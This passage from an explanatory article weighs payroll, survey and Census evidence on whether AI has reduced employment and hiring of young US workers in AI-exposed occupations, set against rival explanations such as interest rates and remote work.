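She also said she would change her mind if she saw massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. A recession would make both harder to interpret, since it lengthens unemployment for nearly everyone and shifts the mix of jobs even without new technology. Researchers would have to compare exposed workers with others equally vulnerable to the downturn, and the Fed papers suggest that exposed workers would already be taking longer to find jobs when it began.

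The test may come soon. Lichtenberg reported that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One month of job losses does not establish a recession, and the Budget Lab's October update came out seven weeks before the November figures.

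## Payroll records and the Stanford findings on young workers

Household surveys include too few people in their early twenties to track them by occupation. Payroll records are much better for this. ADP, the largest US payroll processor, serves firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used some of its records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper that came out five weeks before the Yale study. Their main ADP sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

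They used GPT-4's ratings of AI exposure to sort occupations into fifths, and divided workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. Each fifth has a similar number of occupations, but the number of workers differs. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the sample's employment and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month.

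Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while among workers aged 35 to 49 in those same occupations it grew by about 10%. In the other three fifths, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 also grew by about 10%.

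### From 13% to 19%

The paper's current headline comes from the two figures for young workers. For every 100 of them in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers, there would have been 110:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment of these workers is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the comparison group. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs, because nearly half of the 21-point gap comes from growth in the comparison group, which includes home health aides and stock clerks. If that group had grown by only 5%, the shortfall would be 15%, even with the same number of young software developers employed.

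| Version of the paper | Data to | Headline | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13%, firm-adjusted | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16%, firm-adjusted | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19%, kept-pace | 19% |

The 13% and 16% figures came from a statistical model that removes changes affecting a whole firm. If a bank cuts every kind of job by a tenth, the model attributes none of that cut to AI exposure. It measures a decline only if employment of the bank's exposed young workers falls relative to that of its other staff. The kept-pace shortfall isn't adjusted this way, so the right comparison over time is between 15% and 19%.

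Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they changed the headline figure because the simpler one requires no modelling choices. That is reasonable, but the model's results also weakened in the same revision, after the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 log points (roughly, per cent) to 5.3, which is not statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at 12.8. With looser rules, both declines are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3. The firm-adjusted evidence still suggests a decline, but it no longer supports a precise estimate of its size.

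### How both studies can be right

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. An 11% fall among them therefore removes at most this share of all employment:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6%

In the dashboard, the age group is 7.4% of the sample, which lowers the figure to just under 0.5%. Counting both the jobs that disappeared and the growth missed by exposed young workers raises it to about 0.9%.

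A loss of this size would barely change the Budget Lab's measures. The two most exposed fifths of occupations account for 66% of the sample's employment. If they lost jobs equal to 0.5% of total employment and nothing else changed, their share would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the sampling margin of about 0.3 points in one month of the CPS. Job growth among older workers in the same occupations would further hide the loss, since the dissimilarity index does not separate workers by age.

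The first of the six facts in the Stanford team's August 2026 revision is that there is no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement, and the revision cites the Budget Lab's study in support. Nine days after the Yale study came out, Chandar (2025) wrote in *AI and Labor Markets* that AI's effect on total employment was probably small, citing Gimbel and her co-authors, but that AI might be reducing entry-level hiring in exposed jobs. He had looked at the CPS before working on the payroll data and expected to find a minimal effect. After seeing the payroll results, he changed his mind about young workers but not about the economy as a whole.

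The headlines contradicted each other much more than the studies did. The studies differ on how large the decline is outside ADP's clients and how much of it AI caused.

### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

The American Community Survey (ACS), a Census Bureau survey much larger than the CPS, offers a national check. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. The confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less growth to 1.1 points more, so the true difference could be zero. In the ADP sample, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

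Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the ACS. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind by 7.4 points in ADP but pulled ahead by 24.5 in the ACS.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the ACS. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights it uses to scale respondents up to the whole population. Counting respondents without those weights widens the national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which still leaves more than eight points unexplained.

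The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The main analysis leaves out firms that opened after January 2021, so a graduate who joins a two-year-old startup would appear in the ACS but not in that analysis. The result is similar when the team includes firms that enter or leave ADP's records, but very small businesses remain scarce. The payroll evidence is therefore good for white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

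Government payroll records support the direction of the result. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them (Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*). Tucker compared industries rather than occupations, so the 12% figure doesn't directly test the 19% figure.

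### Is it education?

Jobs more exposed to AI tend to need degrees. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so something that hurt young graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. In the sample of firms that ADP has served since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for each occupation's share of graduates reduces the fall to 9 points. Among firms followed since 2021, the same control reduces the fall from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

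Whether to control for education depends on what it is a proxy for. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is better. But language models are particularly good at codified knowledge, the kind textbooks and courses can teach, so workers with degrees may also be more likely to hold jobs that AI can do. In that case, controlling for education would remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

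Occupations with few graduates provide some evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations still fell relative to less exposed ones, and the gap extends to workers aged up to 30. Poor teaching during the pandemic can't easily explain this, but older office software might, since many of the exposed jobs without degree requirements are clerical, and clerical work was shrinking long before ChatGPT.

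### Did the decline start too early?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. Both work at Google, which sells AI. Their main evidence comes from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the employment decline that the Stanford team found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August, so companies could hardly have used it to replace junior staff before then.

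Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can appear to affect only young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay level because younger colleagues age into them. Postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have in fact fallen roughly in parallel.

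Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. They estimated the chance that a worker in each occupation was claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, that chance began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. A model that leaves out interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after November 2022, but the effect disappears once the model allows exposed jobs to respond differently to rates.

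Frank and colleagues acknowledge that insurance claims are a poor guide to people who have never had a job, so they also analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release. This is their strongest evidence against treating November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. It is less informative about later years because the job start dates end in December 2024.

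The Stanford team replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but barely affected by AI. In the later revision of *Canaries*, controlling for rate sensitivity leaves the 18-point decline almost unchanged. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss what higher rates did to software companies and banks.

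In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' firm-adjusted model, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they concede that the earlier falls were at least partly due to other factors. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline because companies had better tools by then. The kept-pace shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes losses that AI probably didn't cause.

The pandemic also complicates the baseline. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, so a simple return to normal can't explain them.

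The Stanford team's main argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that by July 2026, employment of exposed workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen year on year for 34 months in a row. The argument is good but not decisive, because a single cut in hiring takes years to work through an age group. If an occupation hires only 22-year-olds and permanently reduces its intake by 20% in spring 2022, the 22–25 group shrinks by about 5% of its original size each year until spring 2026, even if nothing else changes. Real employers also hire people aged 23 to 25, so the adjustment should be faster. Interest rates therefore become a weaker explanation the longer the decline lasts.

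Remote work is another possible explanation, because juniors may be harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online profiles and job postings. When the Stanford team applied the same method to ADP's records, the AI link grew stronger and the remote-work link faded.

### Automation and age

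The strongest evidence that AI is a cause comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Like the Budget Lab, the Stanford team used Anthropic's records to separate automation from augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30. At 50 and over, it was under one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Occupations higher on augmentation showed no decline for young workers and small gains for workers over 40.

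The Budget Lab found no clear relationship between automation and employment when it looked at workers of all ages together. That is compatible with the Stanford findings on young workers, because in an occupation where 7.4% of workers are aged 22 to 25, a 10-point difference for that group changes total employment by only about 0.7%.

Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain why the decline is larger in occupations where AI is used to automate work and smaller among older workers. But the main measure of automation uses Claude conversations from early 2025, more than two years after the decline began, and covers some occupations poorly. Later releases, which include business use, gave a similar result, but they also come from Anthropic's customers. Pay data are little help in choosing between explanations. Base salaries have hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations,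 but ADP's figures exclude bonuses and stock, and employers often adjust hiring before pay.

### Missing hires

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, hiring is what changed for young workers in exposed jobs after 2022. These workers are not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before, and separations have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

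An occupation can shrink quickly when employers hire fewer people. In a group of 1,000 junior analysts, 250 might move on each year and be replaced by 250 new hires. If employers hire only 200, the group shrinks by 5% in a year without any layoffs.

Fifty laid-off analysts would mostly appear in the CPS as unemployed analysts. The 50 people who were never hired as analysts are much harder to identify. Some take jobs in shops or restaurants and count as employed, some return to university or stop looking for work, and the survey doesn't link the rest to the analyst jobs they didn't get. A large fall in hiring can therefore produce only a small rise in unemployment, and almost none among analysts.

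Two September 2026 studies of graduates illustrate the problem. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the CPS. They looked at June to August 2026 because the rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

In the Census Bureau working paper *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) found considerable harm to new graduates. They scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates had usually entered, then examined records of graduates' employment and earnings. For the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having a job one quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino reported that about half of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as retail and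 restaurants.

These results conflict less than they seem. If a tenth of graduates took the most exposed majors, a five-point fall in their employment would lower the rate for all graduates by only half a point. A survey of 3,000 graduates with an unemployment rate of 8% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, which is larger than that fall. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four summers, so harm that began in 2023 is already part of their baseline. A computer science graduate working at a supermarket till counts as employed in both datasets, but only the Census records show the lower pay.

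The Census paper is the better guide to what happened to these graduates, though it can't show how much of the damage AI caused. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT. The gaps narrow as graduates gain experience and change jobs, but neither employment nor earnings fully recovers in the period the researchers could observe.
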